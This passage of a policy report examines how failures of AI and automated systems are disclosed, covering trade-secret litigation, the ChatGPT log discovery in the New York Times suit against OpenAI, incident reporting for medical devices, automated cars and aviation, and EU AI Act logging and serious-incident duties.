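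Under that standard, a developer could keep the failed repairs in an incident report secret but would struggle to withhold the whole report. However, the ruling concerns files held by EU bodies. National authorities apply their own access laws, and the EU's AI Act adds separate confidentiality rules.

A company can also go to court before an agency releases anything, as Waymo did in California. In early 2021 Waymo applied to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for a permit to deploy driverless cars and answered its follow-up questions. Someone requested the file that October. Waymo redacted parts of it, including how its cars perform basic driving tasks and interact with support staff. The requester challenged the redactions, and the DMV said it would release everything unless a court stopped it. Engadget's *Court rules that Waymo can keep its robotaxi emergency protocols a secret*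 describes the suit Waymo then filed.

In *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022), the Sacramento County Superior Court granted a preliminary injunction, which blocks release while a case continues. California lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it unless secrecy would "tend to conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice". Nobody tried to give the court evidence of either. The DMV did not oppose the injunction, and the requester never appeared, which Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022) calls a key factor in the outcome.

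The ruling is weak authority for treating safety answers as trade secrets, because the judge heard only Waymo's side. It is better evidence of a practical problem, which is that the company has a strong reason to pay for lawyers, while the agency may not care about the result and the person who requested the information may be unable to afford a court case.

### The dispute over ChatGPT logs

A party to a lawsuit can obtain records that no contract or public-records law would give it. The largest example involving an AI system is the copyright suit The New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles to build their models. Other news organisations later joined. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced or drew on their work.

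In 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the products the order covered and says the duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. The news organisations also sought copies of existing logs. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), they first asked for 1.4 billion conversations and later for 20 million, which OpenAI drew at random from December 2022 to November 2024.

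| OpenAI product | Preservation order | Sample of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Covered | Included |
| ChatGPT Team, later renamed Business | Covered | Left out |
| API without zero data retention | Covered | Left out |
| API with zero data retention | Left out | Left out |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Left out | Left out |

OpenAI would therefore have kept requests from an integrator that bought the ordinary API beyond the usual 30 days while the order was in force. This would not have helped a benefits agency investigate a payslip, because OpenAI could use the preserved data only to meet its legal obligations. OpenAI had no stored requests to preserve for customers with zero retention.

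OpenAI objected that nearly all the users in the sample had no connection to the lawsuit, and that handing over their conversations created a security risk. It removed identifying details and offered to search the sample and provide only the relevant conversations. Judge Wang rejected that offer, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026, finding that Wang had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the logs.

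According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When chats become evidence* (2026), part of the reasoning was that conversations containing none of the plaintiffs' articles could still help OpenAI argue fair use. Similarly, a search that returns only failures isn't enough to calculate a failure rate.

Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Judge Wang ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to produce 88 million more output logs. The logs dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. Logs from before a repair are particularly useful because they may be the only evidence of how common the fault was.

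Even a court depends on what a company reveals about its own records. In July 2026 the news organisations suing OpenAI asked for sanctions, accusing it of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that they based their motion partly on an OpenAI employee's testimony, which they said contradicted the company's earlier statements. These are one side's allegations. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in early November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial.

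Some of the country's largest news organisations needed about two years to get the order for the 20 million conversations upheld. An applicant who lost housing money could also request logs in a lawsuit, but would probably need only a few records and would have to request them before the developer deleted them.

### Disclosure under seal and publication

A regulator with investigative powers can demand records without first suing anyone. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios reported that the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that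 month.

These subpoenas may give the FTC incident records that no customer has seen, but customers will not automatically see them. The FTC Act exempts material the agency obtains by subpoena in such an investigation from public-records requests. Some of that material could become public if the FTC brings a case.

The court in the ChatGPT dispute imposed similar limits. Only the Times' outside lawyers and their technical consultants could examine the 20 million conversations, and the newspaper could not publish them. If the lawyers had found a pattern of dangerous medical answers, they could not simply have written an article about it.

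Disclosing a trade secret in confidence preserves it because the recipient has a duty to protect it, but publication destroys it permanently. Trade secrecy can therefore be a good reason to keep a developer's diagnosis out of a public report but a weak reason to withhold it from a regulator. In *Monsanto*, O'Connor made a related distinction between use of the data inside the EPA, which might weaken the company in the US market, and publication, which would also expose it to competitors abroad.

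The same distinction affects employees who want to report a fault. US law protects a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. It also protects a person who discloses a secret in a sealed court filing. The EU directive can protect even someone who reveals wrongdoing publicly, if they acted in the general public interest. But a model that misreads one payslip in 10,000 may not break any law, and an employee who published that figure could not count on either protection.

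## What medical-device, vehicle and aviation reporting systems collect and disclose

In some industries, companies have to report failures regardless of their contracts. US law requires reports on medical devices and automated cars, and many of these products now run on AI. Aviation also has voluntary systems, in which pilots and airlines report failures that hurt nobody and in return get protection from punishment. No such system covers the payslip tool, but the ones for medical devices, cars and aviation show what one might produce.

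| | Medical devices | Automated driving | Aviation near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred | A crash above a set severity with the system in use up to 30 seconds before | Anything the reporter thinks unsafe |
| Who files | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must; patients and doctors may | 106 companies named in an order | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, by choice |
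| Deadline | 30 days for manufacturers, or five working days in urgent cases; ten working days for hospitals | Five days for serious crashes, the middle of the next month for others | None, but ten days to qualify for protection |
| Who sees the full report | The regulator | The regulator | Analysts outside the regulator |
| What the public sees | Most of the report, without personal details or trade secrets | The report, minus personal details and up to three confidential fields | Selected reports, without identities |

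### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including software that diagnoses patients. It requires manufacturers to report a malfunction that would probably cause serious harm if it happened again, even if nobody was hurt. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but not malfunctions. If a radiologist catches an AI tool's mistake before it harms a patient, the hospital does not have to tell anyone, and the manufacturer may never learn of it.

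The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. According to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, each report names the device and its manufacturer, classifies the event as a malfunction, injury or death, and gives the dates, a description of what happened and the manufacturer's comments.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is the first systematic study of what FDA's database of device reports contains on AI. It matched 823 AI devices to only 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, while FDA receives more than two million device reports a year.

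Two products account for 63% of the 943 reports. A bioMérieux laboratory system that identifies microbes had 319, mostly for naming the wrong organism, and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor had 275. Babic and colleagues' statement that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports is inconsistent with their own table. The four largest product categories contain 776 reports, or 82%, so no four devices can exceed that share. The two products with the most reports aren't necessarily worse than others, since they may have more users or their manufacturers may report more diligently.

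Many of the reports lack basic facts. None of the 943 gives the location of the event, 32% have no date (against 22% for devices in general), and 30% omit the reporter's occupation (against 13%). The study also gives 73% as the share of AI reports that don't show whether the reporter was a health professional, although its counts (610 of 943) work out at 65%. Location matters particularly for AI, because a model trained on one hospital's patients may do badly on another's. Manufacturers can't always fill these gaps. DarioHealth noted in one report that the user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff.

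The categories also capture events that may have nothing to do with the device. Both deaths in the sample involved users of the glucose monitor, and neither family's account gave a reason to blame the device. Device failures that go unreported are harder to find. If a hospital's patients change and a diagnostic model slowly becomes less accurate, no single result looks like a malfunction, and a doctor whose patient deteriorates after a missed diagnosis attributes the decline to illness rather than a software fault. Babic and colleagues conclude that FDA's concept of a malfunction fits neither this kind of drift nor bias against particular groups. The coding system used in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* has 27 top-level categories of device problem, and one of them covers all software problems.

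MAUDE doesn't record how often a device is used, so researchers have to guess how common adverse events are. *An Analysis of the Food and Drug Administration Manufacturer and User Facility* examined 1,016 adverse events involving a magnetic rod that surgeons implant in children with curved spines. The manufacturer's figures on how many children had the rods were not available, so the researchers took an earlier source's figure of 3,000 patients by 2019 and assumed another 3,000 since then. That gave about one event for every six children. If only 1,000 more children had received rods since 2019, there would have been about one event for every four.

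FDA has begun to explore more direct ways to measure how AI devices perform. In January 2025 it published draft guidance that encouraged manufacturers to plan for monitoring after sale. That September it asked the public which measures, data sources and warning signs would reveal a decline in performance, and took comments until 1 December. It later announced TEMPO, a pilot for digital health devices, and invited companies to express interest from January 2026. Participants may offer certain devices without first meeting some of FDA's requirements if they collect real-world performance data and share it with the agency. The pilot could produce the rates that MAUDE lacks, but only for a few dozen products at most. In January 2026 FDA revised its guidance to widen the range of software for doctors that it does not intend to regulate as a device, and reporting duties don't apply to such software.

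### Crashes of automated cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has a reporting rule specifically for automation, the Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control speed while a person supervises.

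NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current rules. It took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from its issue that April. A company has five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle had to be towed. Companies must report many less serious crashes involving these systems monthly, including any likely to have caused more than $1,000 of damage. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

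The deadline runs from the day the company hears of the crash, even if it hears only through a news story or lawsuit and has confirmed nothing. The company therefore can't delay a report until its own investigation ends, but early reports can be wrong or incomplete. It must update them if it learns more, though it isn't required to seek further information.

The 2025 amendment dropped the reporting requirement for Level 2 crashes whose only consequence was a tow, and for many minor collisions. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the order's survival but objected that it did little about underreporting. Underreporting is greatest for Level 2 systems. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, some cars send crash data to the manufacturer almost immediately, while other manufacturers learn of a crash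 only if the owner contacts them. A company with better telemetry can therefore appear to have more dangerous cars.

NHTSA reviewed the order again in 2026 and left it unchanged. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published that May, the agency declined to collect data on near misses or the total distance each company's cars drive. It described the order as an early-warning tool, not meant for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and said it could request mileage during an investigation. This is reasonable for finding defects, since one strange crash can justify an investigation. But without total mileage, the public cannot calculate crash rates from the reports, which number about 9,500 a year by NHTSA's estimate.

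NHTSA plans to make the order a permanent regulation. The Office of Management and Budget lists a separate NHTSA project on assessing automated driving, which would include measures for tracking safety outcomes.

### What Tesla and Waymo withheld

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, including the company's name, the car's make and model, the type of road and what the car hit. A company may claim confidentiality for only three fields: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. The order notifies companies that NHTSA will publish everything else, so they would struggle to use the public-records exemption at issue in *Argus Leader*.

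The narrative is usually the most informative field. NHTSA tells companies to bracket only the words that are truly confidential, but it withholds everything they properly claim as confidential until its chief counsel rules on the claim. A company can therefore keep a whole narrative private, at least for a time, by claiming all of it.

For most of a year, Tesla withheld the narratives of all its robotaxi crashes as confidential, while Waymo and the other operators of automated driving systems filed detailed accounts. Tesla withdrew its confidentiality claims in May 2026, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* published the narratives. In six of the 17 crashes, the Tesla was stationary when someone else hit it. In two others, a remote human operator had taken control and driven into a fence or a construction barricade. Engadget's *New crash data highlights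 the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that other companies' remote staff typically advise the software instead of driving the car.

The facts kept secret included some that favoured Tesla as well as some that counted against it. None of the published narratives describes how the software works, so it is hard to see what trade secret they contained. According to Electrek, Tesla had argued that competitors could use the information to judge its progress.

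Tesla had a better argument for keeping confidential the technical files that NHTSA requested about eight crashes in March 2026. Tesla wrote in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) that the files revealed details of its software, the data its cars record and how it investigates incidents. A rival's engineers could learn from such material, which is more like a fault diagnosis than an accident report.

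Tesla has not changed its practice for its driver-assistance systems. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla redacts 99.9% of these narratives, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. Tesla files about 85% of the industry's Level 2 reports, so most of the public record has no explanation of what happened. Its large share may reflect good telemetry and heavy use. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes where Teslas had stopped in moving traffic with driver assistance on, and Tesla redacted the reasons.

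Lambert identifies some of the fatal crashes in Tesla's redacted reports by matching the city, car, road and time with local news. But a news story can show only that a crash took place, not why the software stopped the car.

Published crash narratives vary in how much they disclose. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces an account from June 2026 that describes the lanes, the traffic light, the path of the speeding SUV and the point of impact. It also places Scottsdale, Arizona, in California, which suggests that the text receives little checking. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* includes a three-sentence Tesla narrative from September, which reports that a robotaxi hit a pothole at about 29 miles per hour and that a passenger said they had sought medical care. But Waymo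 also withholds information, and it went to court to keep parts of its California permit file secret.

Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA that it supported renewing the order but remained concerned about these redactions. The agency replied that it was bound by confidentiality law and would continue to review what it could release.

### California's disengagement reports

California required companies testing automated cars in the state to report their mileage, which NHTSA does not collect, and their disengagements. A disengagement occurs when a car leaves autonomous mode because the technology failed or because safety required the test driver to take over. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) analysed 479 of these events from December 2017 to November 2019. The mileage below is calculated from its rates.

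| Company | Disengagements | Approximate miles | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2,700,000 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 1,280,000 | 0.120 |
| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | 0.593 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 191,000 | 0.225 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate. Zoox had about a quarter as many, at seven times the rate.

Even these rates can mislead, because each company decided which takeovers were necessary for safety. In its 2018 report, Apple averaged one disengagement about every 1.1 miles over the year. From July, it also counted "important disengagements" separately, and found only 28 in 56,135 miles, or about one every 2,000 miles. Most of the difference came from what Apple counted, not from improvements to its cars. A company with nervous test drivers could also report more disengagements than one whose drivers waited longer, and a dangerous manoeuvre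 would not count if the driver failed to intervene.

Trends in disengagement rates also need careful interpretation. Waymo's rate fell by about 2% a month, which a simple calculation suggests is probably an improvement. That calculation assumes that disengagements occur independently, but the variance in the monthly counts was about twice what independence would predict. Pan and colleagues therefore widened the margin of error by roughly the square root of two, and could then no longer distinguish Waymo's trend from no change. Cruise's rate fell by 7% a month and Pony AI's by 14%, and both declines were still distinguishable from no change after the correction.

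### Forty reports against ten

Dividing failures by use solves part of the problem, but someone has to choose the unit of use. For example, one payslip tool, product A, might stay open while caseworkers talk to applicants and produce two summaries an hour. Another, product B, might process files in batches and produce 20 an hour.

| | Product A | Product B | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure reports | 40 | 10 | A |
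| Hours of use | 200,000 | 10,000 | |
| Reports per 1,000 hours | 0.2 | 1.0 | B |
| Summaries | 400,000 | 200,000 | |
| Reports per 100,000 summaries | 10 | 5 | A |

Measured per hour, B looks five times worse than A, and chance is very unlikely to explain so large a gap, even with only ten reports. Measured per summary, A looks twice as bad as B, although that difference is only just larger than chance would readily produce. The summary is the better unit here because each one is an opportunity to misread a wage, while an hour in which nobody uses the tool exposes no applicant to an error.

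The ranking can change again if one company finds a larger share of its own failures than the other. Suppose A's automatic checks catch 80% of its errors, while B's manufacturer relies on complaints and hears of 10%. The true totals would then be 50 errors for A and 100 for B, or 12.5 and 50 per 100,000 summaries. If a regulator published only the report counts, 40 for A and 10 for B, the safer product would look four times worse, and its manufacturer would have a reason to stop checking.

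### Near misses in aviation

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System exists because one airline's warning did not reach another. In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not hear about the incident.

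The Aviation Safety Reporting System has operated since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, pays for it, but NASA runs it because NASA has no power to punish pilots. A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant fills in a form about their role, the aircraft, the conditions and what happened. NASA's analysts read the report, may call the person for details, and then remove anything that could identify them. The analysts warn the FAA and others about urgent hazards and put a selection of reports in a public database. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

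People who report also get some protection from punishment. A federal regulation (14 CFR 91.25) bars the FAA from using the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it will normally waive the penalty for a person who reported it within ten days, as long as the violation was not deliberate and the person has had no other violation in the past five years. The FAA can still record the violation.

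This arrangement collects explanations that sensors can't provide, such as why two pilots misheard the same instruction. But it can't show how common a problem is, because people choose what to report. Pilots have the strongest reason to file when they fear a penalty, so the database probably overrepresents rule violations compared with hazards that involved no violation.

Under a voluntary programme, airlines download data from their aircraft after ordinary flights and use software to find events such as an approach that is too fast. The software applies the same limits to every flight, so the count doesn't depend on pilots' willingness to report, and the airline also knows how many flights were uneventful. Usually only a designated person, often from the pilots' union, can find out who was flying. FAA regulations bar the agency from using the data against airlines or crews, except in cases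 of criminal or deliberate acts.

Since 2007 many airlines have also pooled such data in a programme called ASIAS. MITRE, a nonprofit company, holds the data under agreements with the airlines and the FAA that restrict its use to safety. An airline can compare its rate of unstable approaches with the industry's rate but cannot see the rate of any named competitor. The public sees very little of this data, and federal law exempts voluntarily submitted safety data from public-records requests.

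Good data does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. That March the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, reported on 944,179 commercial flights there since October 2021. Helicopters and airliners had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times, and much closer in 85 of those cases. The board's chair said the FAA could have used this data to spot the danger before the collision. The public had almost no access to the data, so few people outside the programme could ask why the FAA had not done so.

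### What carries over to general-purpose AI

Aviation's protection for people who report would work for AI with some changes. A caseworker who corrects an AI tool's wrong income figure has seen a near miss, and could describe it to a body that neither sells the tool nor punishes agencies. Pilots report partly to protect their licences, but caseworkers have no licence at stake and would mainly need protection from their employer and from the confidentiality clauses in its contracts. Some proposals call for frontier AI developers to report near misses too.

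NHTSA's short list of confidential fields would also work well for AI systems, with two changes. Companies should not be able to withhold the system's version, because without it nobody could tell whether an update caused the failures. The narrative should be public by default, and the regulator should rule on each redaction by a fixed date, to prevent the kind of withholding seen in Tesla's reports. NHTSA's rule that one report per crash is generally enough would also need to change, because in the payslip case the agency, the integrator and the cloud host each hold a different part of the record. NHTSA already requires separate reports from companies whose information differs.

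Pooling data under a neutral custodian is harder to copy for AI systems. An airline's software can detect a fast approach from the aircraft's speed, but someone has to compare an AI-written summary with its source, such as a payslip, to find an error. Companies could pool the results of these checks if they first agreed on how to choose the sample and what counts as an error.

Choosing which event should trigger a report is also difficult. A crash or a trip to hospital is easy to recognise, but a family that wrongly loses its housing money may never learn that a model was involved. For decisions about benefits, a successful appeal could trigger a report. This would miss everyone who didn't appeal, but the company could not avoid reporting cases by redefining the event, as Apple did with most of its disengagements. Other uses, such as legal research or tutoring, would need their own triggers,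 and some may have no suitable event.

Device regulation also depends on an intended purpose, because a device malfunctions when it fails to do what its manufacturer said it would do. A general-purpose model has no such purpose, but the payslip tool does, so the reporting duty could apply to the finished product. Every report would include the underlying model's version, so a regulator could see whether tools from different integrators failed after the same model update. The duty would not cover failures that occur when a caseworker pastes a payslip into a general chatbot, because nobody designed or tested the chatbot for that task.

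Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about an AI system expires when its model, its tools or the documents it draws on change. Error counts therefore have to start again with each version, and frequent changes leave less time to detect rare faults. Pooling data across agencies makes up for much of this, since the 500 agencies in the earlier example would together encounter about 50 errors in a new version's first two weeks.

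For AI agents, Pan and colleagues suggest measuring use in hours of work or tool calls. They found no public collection of failures that records use this way, and they warn that existing registries of agent incidents are useful for finding similar cases but not for calculating failure rates. Adding the number of uses to each report would take little extra work, because developers and cloud hosts already count them for billing.

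## EU duties that apply whatever the contract says

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to log, monitor and report on "high-risk" AI systems, and a contract cannot waive these duties. Most of these systems perform listed tasks, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets public benefits, and others keep products such as medical devices and lifts safe. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the finished system on the market under its own name. In the payslip case, the integrator is the provider, the developer is its supplier, and the benefits agency is the deployer.

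If the agency were in the EU, its tool would probably be high-risk, because that category includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The integrator could claim an exemption for systems that only do preparatory work, since a caseworker reads the summary and then makes the decision. But systems that profile people don't qualify, and profiling includes automatically evaluating someone's economic situation, so a regulator could reject the claim. The integrator would first assess for itself whether the exemption applies, and would have to record its reasoning and show it to national authorities if they ask.

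### Which duties apply now

The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force six days earlier, postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Duty | Article | Who has it | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build automatic logging into the system | 12 | Provider | December 2027 or August 2028 |
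| Keep the logs | 19 and 26 | Provider and deployer | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Agree in writing what suppliers will disclose | 25 | Provider and its suppliers | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Monitor the system in use and inform the provider | 26 | Deployer | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Collect and analyse performance data after sale | 72 | Provider | August 2026 |
| Report serious incidents | 73 | Provider | August 2026 |
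| Keep companies' information confidential | 78 | Authorities | August 2025 |

Where the table gives two dates, the first applies to systems that perform the listed tasks and the second to AI in regulated products.

Companies probably cannot yet be fined under Article 73 of the AI Act for failing to report a serious incident, though a regulator might read the Act differently. The articles on monitoring and incident reports keep their August 2026 dates. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* points out that the postponement covers only Chapter III, and these articles are in another chapter. But they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed. The Act also exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the postponed rules start, unless their design later changes significantly.

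The exemption could last for years because it depends on when the first unit of a given type and model went on sale. An integrator that sells its first copy in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies long afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they haven't changed, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows. A bank that used the same tool to assess loan applicants would have no such deadline. The amendments don't specify whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change of design. If it does, many AI tools will lose the exemption within months because developers release new models so often.

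### What the logs must show and who keeps them

Suppose the integrator first sells the payslip tool in 2028, when all these duties apply, and the tool misreads the applicant's wage on 8 September that year.

The tool must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the recorded events must be relevant to three purposes: spotting when the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. The Act sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. It doesn't specify whether a payslip tool's log must contain the full prompt, the answer or the model version. A log showing only that the tool had produced a summary at 10:14 would be of little use to the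 agency, but the integrator could argue that it met the requirement.

Providers and deployers must keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The log of 8 September would therefore outlast the applicant's appeal. Other EU or national laws, particularly on data protection, can override the six-month minimum. A company that wanted to delete logs sooner could argue that privacy law required it to.

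Each party has to keep only the logs "under its control", and the Act doesn't define control. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the amended text, shows the same limit in the articles for both parties. A clause about hosting can therefore decide who has the duty:

| Where the contract puts the logs | Integrator | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| On the integrator's own servers | Must keep them | Has no duty to keep them |
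| On the agency's servers | Has no duty to keep them | Must keep them |
| With a cloud host, under the integrator's account | Must keep them if it can retrieve or delete them | Has no duty to keep them |
| With a cloud host that gives neither of them access | Can argue that it has no duty | Can argue that it has no duty |

The last arrangement would undermine the rule's purpose, and a court might decide that a company that signed such a contract had control all along. The cloud host has no duty under these articles because it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the payslip tool. Zero data retention at the developer wouldn't excuse the integrator, because the integrator's own product must be able to keep a log.

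The duty to keep logs under Articles 19 and 26 doesn't entitle the agency to a copy if the logs are on the integrator's servers. The agency needs a contract term to get one, which it could add to the EU's model clauses for public buyers.

### How failures are supposed to reach the provider

The agency must monitor the tool on the basis of the provider's instructions and inform the provider "where relevant", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The integrator writes those instructions, so it largely determines how closely the agency has to monitor the tool. It could require the agency to compare a random sample of summaries with the payslips each month, which would produce an error rate. If it only asked the agency to watch for unusual results, the agency would miss most misread wages, because the wrong figures look plausible.

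If the agency has reason to think that the tool presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the tool. It must also tell, without undue delay, the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority, which supervises products on sale. An agency that depends on the tool every day may therefore be slow to conclude that a fault amounts to such a risk.

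Article 72 requires the integrator to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the tool's performance throughout its lifetime. Some of the data may come from deployers, but the Act doesn't require deployers to send regular figures. An integrator with 500 customers would need a contract term requiring each one to report how many times it used the tool and the errors it found. If its customers insist that no outsider may read their content, the integrator may have to rely on them to check the summaries.

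The Act doesn't prescribe a format for this monitoring either. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, had to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The EU replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties start. The EU said it wanted to let companies design monitoring that suits their organisation. This will help small companies, but if two integrators define an error differently, a regulator won't be able to combine their figures.

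The integrator may also have to warn its customers. Article 20, which is also postponed, requires a provider with reason to think that its system doesn't meet the Act's requirements to correct, disable or withdraw it and to inform deployers where applicable. This duty comes closer than any standard commercial term to giving one customer a warning about a fault that another has encountered. But the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and an integrator could argue that one wrong summary in 10,000 meets that standard.

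### What a supplier must tell the provider

The integrator may need information from the developer to explain the misread wage. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

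The article doesn't mention error rates, logs or warnings about new faults. The parties have to decide whether the provider needs them "to fully comply", and the supplier usually has more bargaining power. A model supplier could say that its standard agreement and public documentation are enough. The provider could reply that it can't monitor its own product properly without being told about the model's known faults. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may publish voluntary contract terms, which would help small providers most.

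If the integrator rents the model from a cloud host, the host is arguably the third party "that supplies" the model under the article. The host can sign an agreement but may know little about why the model fails. US federal buyers have a similar problem with GSA's clause.

Under a separate rule, a company that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one becomes the system's provider, with all of a provider's duties. The benefits agency could become a provider this way if it adopted a general chatbot to assess claims. The original provider must then help the new one, and under the 2026 amendments that help includes technical documentation, access for testing and information about "known limitations and failure modes".

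But the original provider can avoid this duty to help by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in its terms of use might be enough. Even without such a sentence, the duty doesn't override trade secrets. To protect its research, a provider could describe the failure modes and withhold its diagnosis of their causes.

The amendments also made breaches of these supplier duties punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Major developers that now offer take-it-or-leave-it terms will have more reason to negotiate, although an authority can fine them only if it decides that a particular agreement was inadequate.

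### Serious incidents

A serious incident is a malfunction or other event involving an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The harm must have happened, so the Act doesn't require reports of near misses. US device law also requires reports of some malfunctions that hurt nobody.

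It isn't clear that the applicant's case would qualify. Losing housing money is serious, but a misread payslip is not obviously a breach of fundamental rights. The argument would be stronger if the tool misread payslips mostly for applicants from one ethnic group, since that could be unlawful discrimination. A lawyer might also rely on EU data-protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate.

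Suppose that the case does qualify, and that the agency realises this on 23 October, when the wrong income figure comes to light. It must immediately inform the integrator, and then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The integrator must report to the authority in the country where the incident occurred. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives three deadlines:

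- Two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, which broadly means a breach that affects people in several EU countries
- Ten days if someone has died
- Fifteen days in other cases

These are outer limits, because a provider must report as soon as it has established that a causal link is at least reasonably likely. The period runs from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so the integrator's report would be due no later than 7 November, ten days before the tribunal's ruling. If its investigation isn't finished by then, it can file an incomplete report and add to it later.

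The integrator must also investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it can't alter the system in a way that might affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects evidence that a company would otherwise be free to destroy by installing a new version. But the rule applies to the integrator as the provider, so a developer could still make the error impossible to reproduce by retiring the old model on its usual schedule.

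Some companies have to report less under Article 73 because other laws already cover them. Providers of medical devices, and certain providers with equivalent reporting duties, have to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties covering incidents.

The Commission missed its 2 August 2025 deadline to publish guidance on what counts as a serious incident. It released a draft with a reporting template on 26 September, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Consultation on the draft closed on 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026.

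### What authorities can see and what they must keep secret

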